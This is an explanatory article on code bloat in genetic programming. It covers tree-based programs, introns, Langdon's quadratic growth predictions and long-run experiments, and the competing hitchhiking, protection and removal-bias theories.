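# Code bloat in genetic programming and the limits of size caps and parsimony pressure

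## Genetic programming and the meaning of bloat

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that evolves a population of computer programs. It scores each program on a task, selects the fitter ones as parents and varies them to make the next generation. John Koza of Stanford University gave the method its standard form in *Genetic programming* (1992), and people have since used it to fit formulas to data, design electronic circuits and control robots. The programs tend to keep growing long after they have stopped improving, which is called bloat. Bloat slows runs down and hides the useful part of a program among code that does nothing. It is somewhat puzzling because the basic method doesn't reward programs for being long.

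### How a run works

Most GP systems store a program as a tree. Take the expression max(x + x, x + 3·y), which Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, use as their first example. The function max sits at the root, the two additions hang beneath it, and the branches end in the variables x and y and the constant 3. Anything that takes arguments is a function and forms an inner node; the variables and constants are terminals and form the leaves. The size of a program is its number of nodes, here nine. Its depth is the longest path from the root to a leaf, counted in steps, here three. Size and depth can come apart a good deal: when every function takes two arguments, a tree of depth 6 may have as few as 13 nodes or as many as 127. (Some systems evolve a plain list of instructions instead of a tree, and there size just means the number of instructions.)

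A run starts from random programs, still usually made with Koza's ramped half-and-half method. For half of the population, the system puts a function at every node until the branch reaches a depth limit. For the other half, it draws from both functions and terminals, so some branches stop early. The limit varies across the population, commonly from 2 to 6. The size of these first programs depends heavily on the numbers of functions and terminals available. If terminals far outnumber functions, drawing from both nearly always gives very short trees, whatever the limit.

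The system then runs every program on a set of inputs, called fitness cases, and scores it by comparing its outputs with the desired ones. This score is the program's fitness. Later steps can put any piece of code anywhere, so every function must accept any value it receives. GP systems therefore modify functions that could fail, usually making division by zero return 1, for example.

Most systems choose parents by tournament. They draw a few programs at random, and the fittest becomes a parent, regardless of its length. Only the order of fitness matters, so a tiny advantage is as good as a large one, and a mediocre program sometimes becomes a parent because the others drawn are worse.

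Subtree crossover makes most of the children, traditionally 90% or more. It picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at that node in one parent with a copy of the subtree from the other. When functions take two arguments, more than half the nodes of any tree are leaves, so choosing nodes uniformly would often only swap two leaves. Koza therefore had crossover pick a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10% of the time. Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one, and in many runs it makes only about 1% of the children. The rest are unchanged copies. The cycle usually repeats for ten to fifty generations, with at least 500 programs in each, and the result is the best program found in any generation.

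### One crossover, counted by hand

Poli and colleagues work through a run small enough to check on paper. The target is x² + x + 1 and the population has four programs. Fitness is the sum of the absolute errors at 21 values of x between −1 and 1, so lower is better.

| Program | What it computes | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x · x) | x² + 1 | 5 | 11.0 |
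| 2 + 0 | 2 | 3 | 17.98 |
| x · (−1 − (−2)) | x | 5 | 28.7 |

Suppose the parent 1 + (x · x) receives code from the parent (x + 1) − 0. In the receiver, the crossover point is the left-hand x, a subtree of one node. In the donor, it is the plus sign, which heads the three-node subtree x + 1. Replacing the first subtree with the second gives the child 1 + ((x + 1) · x), which has 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 nodes and a depth of 3, compared with the receiver's depth of 2. The child equals x² + x + 1, so its error is zero and the run ends.

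The same swap also produces a second child. Replacing x + 1 in the donor with the single x gives x − 0, which has 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 nodes. The two children have ten nodes in total, as their parents did, and every exchange of subtrees conserves the total in this way. Crossover therefore moves code between programs without changing their average size, so any lasting growth under it must come from which children go on to become parents.

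The rest of the new generation is a copy of (x + 1) − 0, a mutant in which x/x has replaced the constant 2, and a three-node program from another crossover. Mean size has risen from 4.5 nodes to 5.

### What counts as bloat

Bloat is growth in program size without a corresponding gain in fitness. The seven-node child has two more nodes than the parent that received the code, but it solves the problem and the parent did not, so its growth is not bloat. If its descendants grew to 20 nodes and then 200, still with an error of zero, that growth would be bloat. Poli and colleagues describe bloat more loosely as "the uncontrolled growth of program sizes", which leaves out fitness. Even the stricter definition does not specify how much fitness must improve to justify a given increase in size, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a population is bloating when it doubles in size while its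 error falls by a thousandth.

Bloat causes two separate problems. The whole population grows, which slows the search, and the final program can be too long for anyone to read or too slow for its eventual use. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Simplifying the final program after the run makes it shorter but saves no time during the search. Keeping the average size down does save time, but the best program may still be among the largest. In the example above, the mean is 5 nodes and the best program has 7.

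According to Poli and colleagues, running time is roughly the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the mean program size and the number of fitness cases. For example, one run of 50 generations, with 100 fitness cases and 500 programs that average 50 nodes, executes about 125 million nodes. If the programs average 1,000 nodes, the same run executes 2.5 billion. Because mean program size grows as a population bloats, the late generations take the longest, although the most productive searching usually happens in the early ones.

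How much computation idle code wastes depends on where it sits. An ordinary function evaluates all its arguments first, so for 0 · X the system computes X in full for every fitness case and then discards the result. A conditional can skip the branch it does not take, so a dead branch uses only memory and the time needed to copy it into children. Idle code also slows the search, because when variation changes only code that has no effect, the child behaves exactly as its parent did and the system runs a full evaluation to get a score it already had.

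### Code that contributes nothing

GP researchers call such code an intron, a term from biology for a stretch of a gene that the cell cuts out before it builds a protein. In GP, an intron is code that one can remove without changing what the program does on the task. Introns can appear by chance, before any evolution has taken place. The four random programs above contain some: the "− 0" in (x + 1) − 0, and the multiplication by −1 − (−2), which equals 1.

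Redundant code comes in two kinds. Inviable code cannot affect the program's result, whatever it is changed to. Unoptimised code runs and is redundant in its current form, but changing it would affect the result.

| Expression | Idle part | Why it has no effect now | If the idle part changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if(FALSE, X, Y) | X | It never runs | Nothing happens | Inviable |
| 0 · X | X | Zero wipes out its value | Nothing happens | Inviable |
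| X − X | The whole expression | Two equal values cancel | They may no longer cancel | Unoptimised |
| X + 1/Y, with Y very large | 1/Y | It is too small to register | It registers once Y is small | Unoptimised |

The last row is a borderline case. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 1/Y is exactly 1 when Y is 10²⁰, and it stays 1 if Y becomes ten times larger or smaller. Most changes to a huge Y therefore don't affect the result, and in practice the code behaves much like inviable code. But it counts as unoptimised because a crossover that replaces Y with 2 adds a half to the result.

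In 0 · X, the label "inviable" applies only to X, not to the zero, because changing the 0 to a 1 would let X affect the result. The label also assumes that X does nothing except return a value. If the instructions in X move a robot, the robot has already moved by the time the multiplication takes place, so X is not an intron.

The difference can greatly change the effect of a mutation. Let P be the perfect seven-node program, and suppose that a run has produced two longer versions of it, P + 0 · (x · x) with 13 nodes and P + (x − x) with 11. Both have an error of zero. If mutation replaces one x in the idle part of each with the constant 1, the 13-node program becomes P + 0 · (1 · x), which is still perfect, but the 11-node program becomes P + (x − 1). Its error over the 21 points rises to 21, which is worse than the error of the constant 2 in the first generation.

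When a program contains a lot of inviable code, a random change is more likely to fall in that code and leave the child with its parent's fitness, which GP researchers call a neutral change. Unoptimised code gives much less protection against harmful changes. Anyone who explains bloat by the protection introns give has to specify which kind of intron they mean, and authors have not always done so.

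### Early reports

This kind of growth appeared before the term "genetic programming" was in use. In 1980, Stephen Smith evolved sets of if-then rules that could vary in size, and the sets tended to grow.

Most of the evolved programs in *Genetic programming* contained code that one could delete without changing the output. To keep huge programs from using too much computing time, Koza capped the depth of crossover offspring at 17. When a child exceeded the cap, one of its parents went into the next generation instead. To get readable answers, he edited the results by hand after the run. The depth cap still leaves plenty of room for bloat, because a full tree of two-argument functions can have well over 100,000 nodes without exceeding it.

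The word intron came into use two years later, along with a more favourable view of the extra code. Angeline (1994) wrote in *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence* that introns emerge naturally from the evolutionary process and protect the developing program from crossover. In a note on the chapter, he says he thinks it was the first paper to connect the extra code with introns, and adds that others in the field think the code is bad, as their term "bloating" reflects. The same code can be both protective and wasteful, since a program that survives crossover intact may still take ten times longer to run.

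### The standard test problems

Much of the experimental work on bloat uses four small problems:

- **Artificial ant:** the program steers a simulated ant over a grid, and its fitness is the amount of food the ant picks up along a broken trail, usually one known as the Santa Fe trail.
- **Even parity:** the program receives several true-or-false inputs and must return true exactly when an even number of them are true.
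- **Multiplexer:** some of the true-or-false inputs form a binary address, and the program must return the data input at that address.
- **Symbolic regression:** the program must be a formula that reproduces given numerical data, as in the x² + x + 1 example.

These problems do not all favour the same sort of tree. Parity and the multiplexer need every input, and the inputs matter about equally, which suits the bushy trees that ramped half-and-half tends to make. The smallest solution to the Santa Fe ant problem has a more irregular shape, and Poli and colleagues describe ramped half-and-half as very poor at finding programs that can follow the trail. This is partly because many of the random programs are too small. A run on the ant problem may therefore need its programs to grow before it can succeed, so a flat limit on growth from the first generation could do harm that it would not do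 on an easy regression.

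## How fast programs grow without a limit

In the late 1990s, William Langdon predicted that in a tree-based run with no size limit, the average program would grow no faster than the square of the number of generations. Doubling the length of a run would then make programs up to four times as large. He based the prediction on his own observation about tree depth and a mathematical result about random trees, and tested it over hundreds of generations in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000).

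### From depth to size

In Langdon's earlier runs with standard subtree crossover, average depth rose almost linearly, by about one level per generation. The rate varied between problems, and he assumed linear growth rather than deriving it.

Trees of the same depth can differ greatly in size, but most shapes lie between a long chain and a full tree. Philippe Flajolet and Andrew Odlyzko calculated in 1982 that the average depth of binary trees with n internal nodes approaches 2√(πn) as n grows.

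Langdon gives a reason to expect evolved trees to look like random ones, though they need not. Late in a run, search rarely finds a better program, so the survivors are those that match the current best. Above a certain size, the proportion of programs that reach a given fitness hardly changes with length. The most common shape among equally fit programs is therefore the most common shape overall, and the population drifts towards it.

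The rest is algebra. Let D be the depth, g the generation and r the number of levels added per generation.

- Depth of a typical tree: D ≈ 2√(πn), so n ≈ D²/4π.
- A binary tree with n internal nodes has n + 1 leaves, so its size is 2n + 1 ≈ D²/2π.
- If D ≈ r·g, size ≈ r²g²/2π.

With one level per generation, starting from zero, this gives:

| Generation | Depth | Internal nodes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
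| 50 | 50 | 199 | 399 |
| 100 | 100 | 796 | 1,593 |
| 200 | 200 | 3,183 | 6,367 |
| 400 | 400 | 12,732 | 25,465 |

Real growth should start more slowly than this, partly because the first trees already have some depth. If they start at a depth of 4, depth goes from 14 to 24 between generations 10 and 20, and its square rises by a factor of 2.9 instead of 4. The formula for depth is also accurate to within 10% only for programs above about 1,000 nodes. For smaller programs, Langdon expected size to grow roughly as g to the power 1.3, with the exponent rising towards 2 later.

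Running time grows with mean program size, so even quadratic growth can make the total time for a run rise with the cube of the number of generations. A run with twice as many generations may take eight times as long.

### The test over 600 generations

Langdon used two simple problems. In the first, a program had to reproduce the quartic polynomial x⁴ − x² at ten random values of x. The second was the 6-multiplexer, which has two address inputs and four data inputs. Fitness is the number of the 64 input combinations that a program gets right. Langdon gave the multiplexer programs only AND, OR, NAND and NOR, so that every function took two arguments and the formula for binary trees applied.

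He made ten runs on each problem, with tournaments of seven, crossover for 90% of the children and no mutation. Each run ended after 600 generations or when a program reached the maximum of one million nodes. He then fitted a power law to mean program size from generation 12 onwards. The predicted limit for the exponent is 2. With an exponent of 1.5, doubling the number of generations multiplies mean size by about 2.8.

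| | Quartic regression | 6-multiplexer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 | 500 |
| Levels added per generation | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Exponent, generations 12 to 50 | about 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Exponent over a long span | 1.9 (to generation 400) | 1.5 (to generation 600) |

On both problems, most generations produced no program better than the best so far, so the growth was bloat even by the strict definition. The average shapes moved along the curve for random trees, as Langdon had predicted. The formula describes the average over runs but is a poor guide to individual runs, which were erratic. Depth sometimes fell for a while, three quartic runs hit the ceiling early, and one never bloated because a three-node program took over around generation 7.

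Programs can soon reach an ordinary limit. On a similar regression problem, Langdon estimated that the average tree would reach Koza's depth cap of 17 in about twelve generations.

### Why the multiplexer runs slowed down

Langdon rejected chance as an explanation for the exponent of 1.5 because the difference between the two problems was statistically significant. He also rejected the idea that the multiplexer trees were too small for the formula to apply, since most had passed 1,000 nodes by generation 90.

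His own explanation is that crossover almost stops changing what very large programs do. In some generations on the multiplexer problem, all 500 programs had the same fitness, although nearly all of them had different code. When all seven programs in a tournament are equally fit, the winner is chosen at random. The share of such tournaments rose towards 100% in all ten runs, so selection became almost entirely random.

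If selection drives growth, growth should then slow. Walter Tackett had concluded in 1994 that average growth is proportional to selection pressure and that programs do not bloat when a system ignores fitness, according to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024). Langdon's result fits this, but he only suggested the explanation because he did not vary selection pressure in these runs.

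A multiplexer program can have only 65 different scores, from 0 to 64, and cannot improve once it scores 64. The quartic score, by contrast, is an average error, which can nearly always change by a tiny amount.

### A hundred thousand generations

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, returned to the 6-multiplexer to see where this leads. He modelled the study on Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which had run for more than 60,000 generations and was still producing beneficial mutations. Langdon's main runs used populations of 500 programs, made every child by crossover, and kept the million-node limit.

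In a typical run, generation 312 was the first in which all 500 programs had a perfect score. Afterwards, a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, and another 28% contained a single worse one. With so few worse programs, selection has very little effect. Each child needs two parents, and each parent is chosen by a tournament of seven, so if x programs in a population of M have poor fitness, the expected number of tournaments that include at least one of them is 2M(1 − (1 − x/M)⁷). For M = 500 and x = 1, this is about 14 tournaments out of 1,000.

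Only a tiny part of each program affected its output. In one tree from generation 400, it was 111 of 15,495 nodes. This part, a few hundred nodes at most, was around the root and changed very little over thousands of generations, while the code around it grew and shrank.

Inviable code explained only part of this stability. The rest came from subtrees that returned the same value in all 64 cases, which Langdon calls constants. They arise because combining inputs tends to lose information. A single input is true in half of the cases, and recording its value in all 64 takes 64 bits. The AND of two different inputs is true in only a quarter of them, and recording its values takes 51.9 bits. The AND of two such results, built from four different inputs, is true in one case in sixteen and takes about 21.6 bits. After many levels the number of bits may reach zero, which means the subtree is a constant.

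Much of this code is unoptimised rather than inviable, because changing something far below a constant could in principle alter the constant's value. Unoptimised code offers little protection in a program as small as P + (x − x), but in these huge trees it protected the core almost completely. Over 500 generations after the first convergence, crossover altered only code beneath a constant in 99.6% of children. An average of 1.9 of these roughly 498 children per generation lost fitness, compared with 0.8 of the other two or so.

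Those few failures kept the trees growing. A random crossover point is more likely to hit the core in a small tree than in a large one, and 90% of the unfit children had inherited their root from a parent of below-average size. These children tended to be small too, so mean size rose slightly when selection removed them, and the increases added up over thousands of generations.

The same reasoning suggests a limit. If C of a tree's S nodes are in the core, crossover hits the core with probability C/S, so in a population of M children, about M·C/S are hit per generation. Once this number falls well below one, selection has too few failures to remove, and size should wander up or down at random. The turning point is near S = M·C, which is 248,500 nodes for 500 programs with an average core of 497 nodes.

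Langdon tested this in ten runs of 100,000 generations with a population of 50 and no size cap. He expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes, but the largest trees in these runs had between 3.6 million and 115 million. Sizes also collapsed, and at the end of each run the average tree was at most 6% of the run's maximum size. The median of the mean sizes was 42,507. The formula therefore gives a rough level around which sizes fluctuate, not a safe maximum for reserving memory. Only two of the ten runs solved the problem, and Langdon did not know the size of the core in any of them.

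### Up to a million generations on a continuous problem

In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) moved to a problem with finely graded scores. The programs had to reproduce x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, and fitness was the mean absolute error. Smaller populations left more memory for each tree.

| Population | Runs | What ended them | Largest tree, in nodes | Fitted exponents | Runs in which all programs shared one fitness value at some point |
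|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | A 15-million-node limit | 14.9 million | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | Lack of memory | 400 million | 1.4 to 2.2 | 6 |
| 48 | 11 | Lack of memory in 7; a million generations in 4 | 397 million | 1.3 to 2.1 in 8 runs | 8 |

The exponents come from generations 10 to 1,000, and most are below 2, in line with the theory. Two runs had exponents above 2, so quadratic growth is a good rule for the average but not a strict bound.

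Many of these populations kept improving, unlike the multiplexer populations. Each run with 4,000 programs set between 389 and 3,583 new fitness records. In one run with 48 programs, the last record came in generation 752,071, from a tree of 13 million nodes. Most of the gains were tiny, since the average error in most of the larger populations ended below 0.0001. A practical user would have stopped much earlier. None of the eleven runs with small populations of 48 programs solved the task.

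Programs kept growing even when selection was very weak. Near the end of one run with 500 programs, an average of only 0.38 programs per generation had lower fitness, but this was enough to double mean tree size over the last 2,819 generations. Langdon and Banzhaf therefore left open whether bloat on continuous problems eventually removes the selection that drives it, as it seems to on the multiplexer.

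Later runs on the same polynomial produced programs of more than two billion instructions. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) again saw improvement continue for up to a million generations. They concluded that depth limited this improvement, because deeply nested expressions disperse the information a change must carry to the output.

### Failed disruption propagation

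A change deep in a tree affects fitness only if it changes the output of every function on the way to the root. If it turns 3 + 5 into 2 + 6, the result is still 8, so everything above the plus sign computes what it did before. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. It can happen in any program, because a deterministic calculation can lose information but cannot create it.

To measure how often it happens, Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that generate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. He chose whole-number arithmetic to rule out rounding as the cause. Ten runs of 1,000 generations without size limits produced ten trees of 771 to 131,159 nodes. He then replaced the value of each node in turn with a random 32-bit integer on each of the 20 test cases and checked the output.

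Of 9.7 million such replacements, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value instead of replacing it gave almost the same result, so the size of the error hardly mattered. Distance from the root mattered more. The number of surviving disruptions fell exponentially with the number of functions they passed through, falling a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels. In most of the trees, the changes that reached the output started within nine levels of the root. Even in the smallest tree, only 7.5% of the nodes could affect any test case when changed.

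Multiplication by zero stopped about a fifth of the disruptions that ended at the same node on all 20 tests. The rest ended at a function that looks up the program's own earlier answers and returns a default value if the index is invalid. The disruption often replaced one invalid index with another, so the function returned the same default.

To evaluate enormous trees faster, a GP system can compute a child's values from the altered node upwards and compare them with the parent's. Once the two agree on every test case, the child's fitness must equal the parent's, so the evaluation can stop. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) reports that this cuts the work by two or three orders of magnitude in large converged populations. The trillion in the title is an equivalent rate, which counts every operation, including those skipped, as if the system had run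 it on every test case.

The same effect is bad for the search. When a mutation does not change the output, fitness stays the same whether or not the change was useful, and evolution becomes a random walk. More tests help only a little. Langdon argues that if tests are independent and equally effective, their combined power grows only with the logarithm of their number. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon followed small changes through random polynomials of up to 750,000 operations and found that deep changes seldom affected fitness, even with 1,501 test cases.

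For single-precision arithmetic, Langdon (2023) put the most evolvable depth at 10 to 100 levels. By the formula above, a typical tree of depth 100 has about 1,600 nodes, and a population that adds one level per generation reaches that depth in about a hundred generations. After that, most of its new code lies too deep for selection to improve. Langdon suggests building large systems from many shallow programs placed side by side, each close to its own inputs and outputs. In principle, this would avoid the problem, but it has not been demonstrated as a way to evolve large software.

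### Long runs with linear programs

The square law depends on trees and subtree crossover. Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf suggested in 1995 that linear machine code programs grow exponentially. Unlike trees, linear programs store the results of instructions in registers, small memory slots that later instructions can read or overwrite.

In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved linear genetic programs for up to 100,000 generations to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic time series. The programs reached four million instructions, and fitness typically still improved hundreds of times in the later stages of a run.

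Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, also tracked information through the evolved programs. Long, fit programs were typically robust to both crossover and mutation, as deep trees are, and their information content fell steadily towards that of the target series. Almost all the instructions moved information between registers without losing any, so a small minority must have caused the loss.

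## Explanations based on code that has no effect

By the late 1990s, GP researchers had three theories in which introns, code that has no effect, cause bloat. Even random programs contain some introns, but their accumulation is harder to explain. Crossover conserves the average program size in a population, so introns can build up only if programs with more of them leave more surviving descendants. Each theory gives a different reason why they would.

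### Hitchhiking

In genetic algorithms that evolve strings of bits, useless bits can spread because they sit next to useful ones, which is called hitchhiking. Tackett (1994), in *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, suggested that hitchhiking also explains bloat. A useful subtree makes a program fitter, so selection picks that program often and crossover copies parts of it into others. If the useful subtree is six levels below the root, crossover copies it alone only when it picks the subtree's top node, but copies it with extra code when it picks any of the six nodes above. Extra code that does no harm therefore spreads along with the useful subtree.

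Tackett looked for hitchhikers with a made-up task, the Royal Road, in which programs score points for containing certain patterns of nodes and don't compute anything. He therefore knew exactly what each piece of code was worth. The most valuable pattern had seven nodes. A program scored 1 if it consisted of this pattern alone and 0.5 if it also contained other code. He recorded the subtrees in populations of 250 programs and ranked each subtree by the highest average fitness that the programs containing it ever reached.

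In one run of 25 generations, only two of the nine top-ranked subtrees had any real value. The constant 3.360636 ranked first even though it had no value, and it averaged 1.1 copies per program at its peak. The seven-node pattern ranked just below it and peaked at an average of about one copy per program, but it always had other code around it, and the run never found the perfect solution.

The ranking makes hitchhiking look somewhat more common than it was. Tackett noticed that the useless subtrees tended to reach their highest average fitness late in the run, when they were nearly extinct and the few remaining copies happened to be in good programs. The run shows that idle code spreads with useful code, but it doesn't measure how much of the growth comes from this.

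His other evidence was the link between growth and selection pressure mentioned in the previous section. It comes from six combinations of selection and crossover, mainly from the first two or three generations, because a size limit held back later growth. An earlier chapter of the dissertation describes the same experiments but reports the opposite, that programs grew faster without selection. Later experiments support the finding that programs don't bloat without selection, according to a review of bloat theories by Silva and Costa (2009).

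Hitchhiking fits this dependence on selection and explains how idle code gets into most of a population. But the explanation is incomplete, because once every good program carries some idle code, it's less clear why programs with 500 idle nodes should do better than programs with 50.

### Protection against crossover

According to the protection theory, code that has no effect spreads because it protects a program's children from damage by crossover. Crossover usually makes a working program worse, and late in a run it rarely produces a better one. A parent whose children behave exactly as it did therefore has an advantage over an equally fit parent whose children are mostly worse. Crossover inside inviable code can't change the result, so a program with more of this code has more undamaged children. These children inherit the extra code, and it becomes more common.

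Tackett traces the idea to Singleton's work in 1993. Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf developed it for linear programs, and Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele developed it for trees. Nicholas McPhee and Justin Miller described a similar tendency towards accurate replication. Terence Soule called the theory the "destructive hypothesis" in his 1998 dissertation on code growth.

To see how large the advantage can be, suppose two programs have the same fitness and the same 10 active nodes, but one also has 10 inviable nodes and the other has 90. Crossover picks a node at random, and any change to the active code ruins the child. The table adds a third program with even more inviable nodes.

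| Inviable nodes | Total size | Chance that one crossover misses the active code | Chance that five in a row miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 3% |
| 90 | 100 | 90% | 59% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 99% | 95% |

The 100-node program has 1.8 times as many undamaged children as the 20-node program. If it starts as 1% of the population and the shorter program makes up the rest, it is in the majority after eight generations. A 1,000-node program has only 10% more undamaged children than the 100-node program. On this theory, the pressure to grow should weaken as programs get longer, which fits the slowdown Langdon saw on the multiplexer.

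Nordin and Banzhaf expressed the idea in 1995 as an "effective fitness", which takes account of the damage crossover does as well as the program's score. A simplified version goes as follows. Let r be the number of times a program becomes a parent, p the share of children made by crossover, d the chance that a hit on active code does harm, and A the number of active nodes out of S in total. Then:

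expected undamaged children = r · (1 − p · d · A/S)

This number rises when S grows and A stays the same. It also rises when A shrinks, so the same pressure favours shorter active code.

The formula assumes that each child undergoes one change, regardless of the child's length. If a mutation operator instead alters each node with a fixed probability, longer programs get more mutations and introns bring no benefit. With a 1% chance per node, all ten active nodes stay unchanged about 90% of the time in both the 20-node and the 100-node program.

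Tackett thought his experiments ruled out the protection theory. He used brood recombination, which makes ten children from a pair of parents and keeps the best two. This should make introns much less valuable. If five of the ten children descend mainly from the 20-node program, at least one of them is undamaged 97% of the time. For the 100-node program the figure is almost 100%, so its advantage falls from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.03. Programs grew faster with broods, although under the protection theory they should have grown more slowly.

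This is decent but not decisive evidence against protection as the only cause. Keeping the best two of ten children is strong selection, which may have increased growth in some other way and hidden a weaker protection effect. Tackett also relied on the first few generations, when crossover still often finds improvements, and protection should matter most after that stage.

### Introns added on purpose

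If introns protect useful code, a designer could provide that protection directly and avoid running idle code. Explicitly defined introns are based on this idea. In a linear program, for example, the system can store a number between two instructions and make crossover more likely to cut there when the number is high. A number that counts as 90 idle instructions protects a program's 10 active instructions as much as 90 real idle instructions would, without adding anything for the computer to execute.

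Explicit introns generally gave good results in linear GP but usually made tree-based GP worse, according to Silva and Costa. This mixed record is not too surprising, because a crossover that misses the active code does no harm but also produces no new behavior. Researchers had already used artificial introns in genetic algorithms, partly as a remedy for hitchhiking. An intron between a useful stretch and a useless one makes crossover more likely to separate them, so introns can keep good code together or break up a bad combination, depending on where they are.

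### Removal bias

In 1998, Soule and James Foster proposed another cause, based on a difference in size between the code that crossover removes and the code it inserts. When crossover affects an inviable subtree, fitness is certain to stay the same only if the removed branch is entirely within the subtree, so this branch can't be larger than the subtree. The branch that replaces it can be any size, because nothing in that position affects the result. Children that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to gain more code than they lose.

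Suppose every program is a full tree of 63 nodes, the receiving parent contains an inviable subtree of 7 nodes, and crossover is equally likely to choose any node.

| Where crossover falls in the receiver | Number of points | Average branch removed | Average branch inserted | Average change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the inviable subtree | 7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | +2.7 |
| Anywhere else | 56 | 5.4 | 5.1 | −0.3 |

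Over all 63 points, the gains and losses cancel exactly, as they must when crossover conserves average size. But the children in the first row are all as fit as their parent, while many in the second row are less fit. Selection removes more of the second group, so the average size of the survivors rises.

Lee Altenberg had suggested a related explanation in 1994. A program can't be smaller than one node but can be arbitrarily large, and he thought this asymmetry might make programs grow even without selection. Tackett found that size did not increase when he ignored fitness, which counts against Altenberg's version. Soule and Foster's version doesn't have this problem because it relies on the loss of harmed children.

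Under the protection theory, a program benefits from having more introns than its rivals. Removal bias, by contrast, can make a population grow even if all its programs have the same share of introns, because each program's neutral children tend to be larger than their parent.

### Crossover that rejects worse children

Soule and Foster tried to separate the two causes by changing the rule for accepting children. Under the strict rule, they kept a child only if it was fitter than its parents, and otherwise replaced it with a parent. Under a more lenient rule, they also kept children that were as fit as their parents.

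Neither rule lets damaged children into the next generation. Both rules copy a parent that produces a bad child, so its line survives with or without introns to protect it. If protection were the only cause of bloat, both rules should stop it.

| Rule | Damaged children | Neutral children | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crossover | Accepted | Accepted | Most |
| Equal or better | Rejected | Accepted | Substantial, but less than standard |
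| Strictly better | Rejected | Rejected | Very little |

The lenient rule reduced growth, which fits the protection theory, but considerable growth remained. Soule, whose dissertation used three test problems from different fields, therefore concluded that protection causes only part of the growth, and he argued that removal bias causes the rest. Neutral children can still accumulate code under the lenient rule, and the strict rule prevents this by rejecting them too. He also found that sparser trees grew faster.

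Sean Luke had a simpler explanation. Both rules copy a lot of parents, and the strict rule probably copies more, so the strict rule may just delay growth. Suppose 2% of crossovers produce a better child and another 50% produce a neutral one. In 75 generations of standard crossover, each place in the population receives a newly altered program 75 times. Under the lenient rule this happens 39 times on average, and under the strict rule only 1.5 times. With so few changes, programs would grow little whatever the cause of bloat.

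There is some evidence against Luke's objection. If copying had stalled the whole search, fitness should have stalled too. Fitness improved more slowly under the strict rule than under the lenient one, but faster than with standard crossover, which produced far more growth, so the search was still working. However, a few good children can improve fitness, and Luke's objection is about how often program size had a chance to change. A fairer test would compare program sizes after the same number of accepted children rather than generations.

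### More damage, more growth

In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002), Soule and Robert Heckendorn added mutations that changed single nodes to make variation more harmful, rather than making crossover less harmful.

Such a mutation replaces one node with another that takes the same number of arguments. It can easily ruin a program, but it doesn't change the program's size. It also doesn't remove or insert a branch, so it can't create removal bias directly. If extra mutations make programs grow faster, they probably do so by making protection more valuable.

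Programs grew more with the added mutations. This is probably the best evidence for the protection theory in trees, partly because the extra mutations don't put copies of parents back into the population, so Luke's objection doesn't apply. The result shows that growth responds to damage, but it doesn't by itself show which code provides the protection.

Soule and Heckendorn also compared the fitness change after each crossover with the sizes of the two branches involved. The larger the removed branch, the more the crossover tended to reduce fitness, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. Removal bias depends on this difference, because children that lose a small branch are more likely to survive, while the branch they receive may be large or small. The finding also makes the theory more general, because the relationship could hold in active code as well as inviable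 code.

But large branches tend to start near the root and small ones near the leaves, so the harm might come from the position of the change rather than the amount of code removed. A correlation with branch size can't separate these two explanations. In 1999, Igel and Chellapilla had already found on three common test problems that the location of a change may matter as much as the choice of operator for some features of the fitness distribution. Luke later based a rival theory on the depth of the change.

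### Luke's marking experiment

The most direct test of the intron theories is to stop introns from giving any protection. Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, did this for inviable code with marking, a technique Blickle and Thiele introduced in 1994. The system marks the inviable parts of each program and prevents crossover from choosing a point inside them.

In the earlier example, crossover can now occur only at the same 10 active nodes in both programs, so it can't miss the active code, and the 80 extra introns no longer help. Marking also blocks removal bias in its original form, because crossover can't exchange a small branch for a large one inside an inviable subtree. If either process was the main cause of bloat, growth should have fallen sharply.

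Marking significantly reduced inviable code, but the trees grew even more than they had without marking. Unoptimised code replaced the inviable code.

Luke concluded that the spread of inviable code is an effect of tree growth, which people had mistaken for its cause. Trees grow for another reason, and larger trees have more room for inviable code. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that at each level on the path from the root there is a 2% chance that a function ignores the branch below. About 10% of nodes at a depth of 5 would then be inviable, compared with about 64% at a depth of 50, even if selection didn't favour inviable code at all.

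The experiment removes inviable code and bloat still occurs, which refutes the claim that tree-based GP needs such code to bloat. This also weakens a common argument from the 1990s, that introns must cause growth because the two increase together.

Luke's experiment doesn't show that inviable code has no effect on growth in ordinary runs, since bloat can have several causes and blocking one may strengthen another. Marking also makes crossover more dangerous, because every change now falls on code that might matter. Soule and Heckendorn later found that programs grow more when variation does more damage. A supporter of the protection theory could therefore argue that the extra growth in Luke's runs was a response to damage, with unoptimised code now providing the protection.

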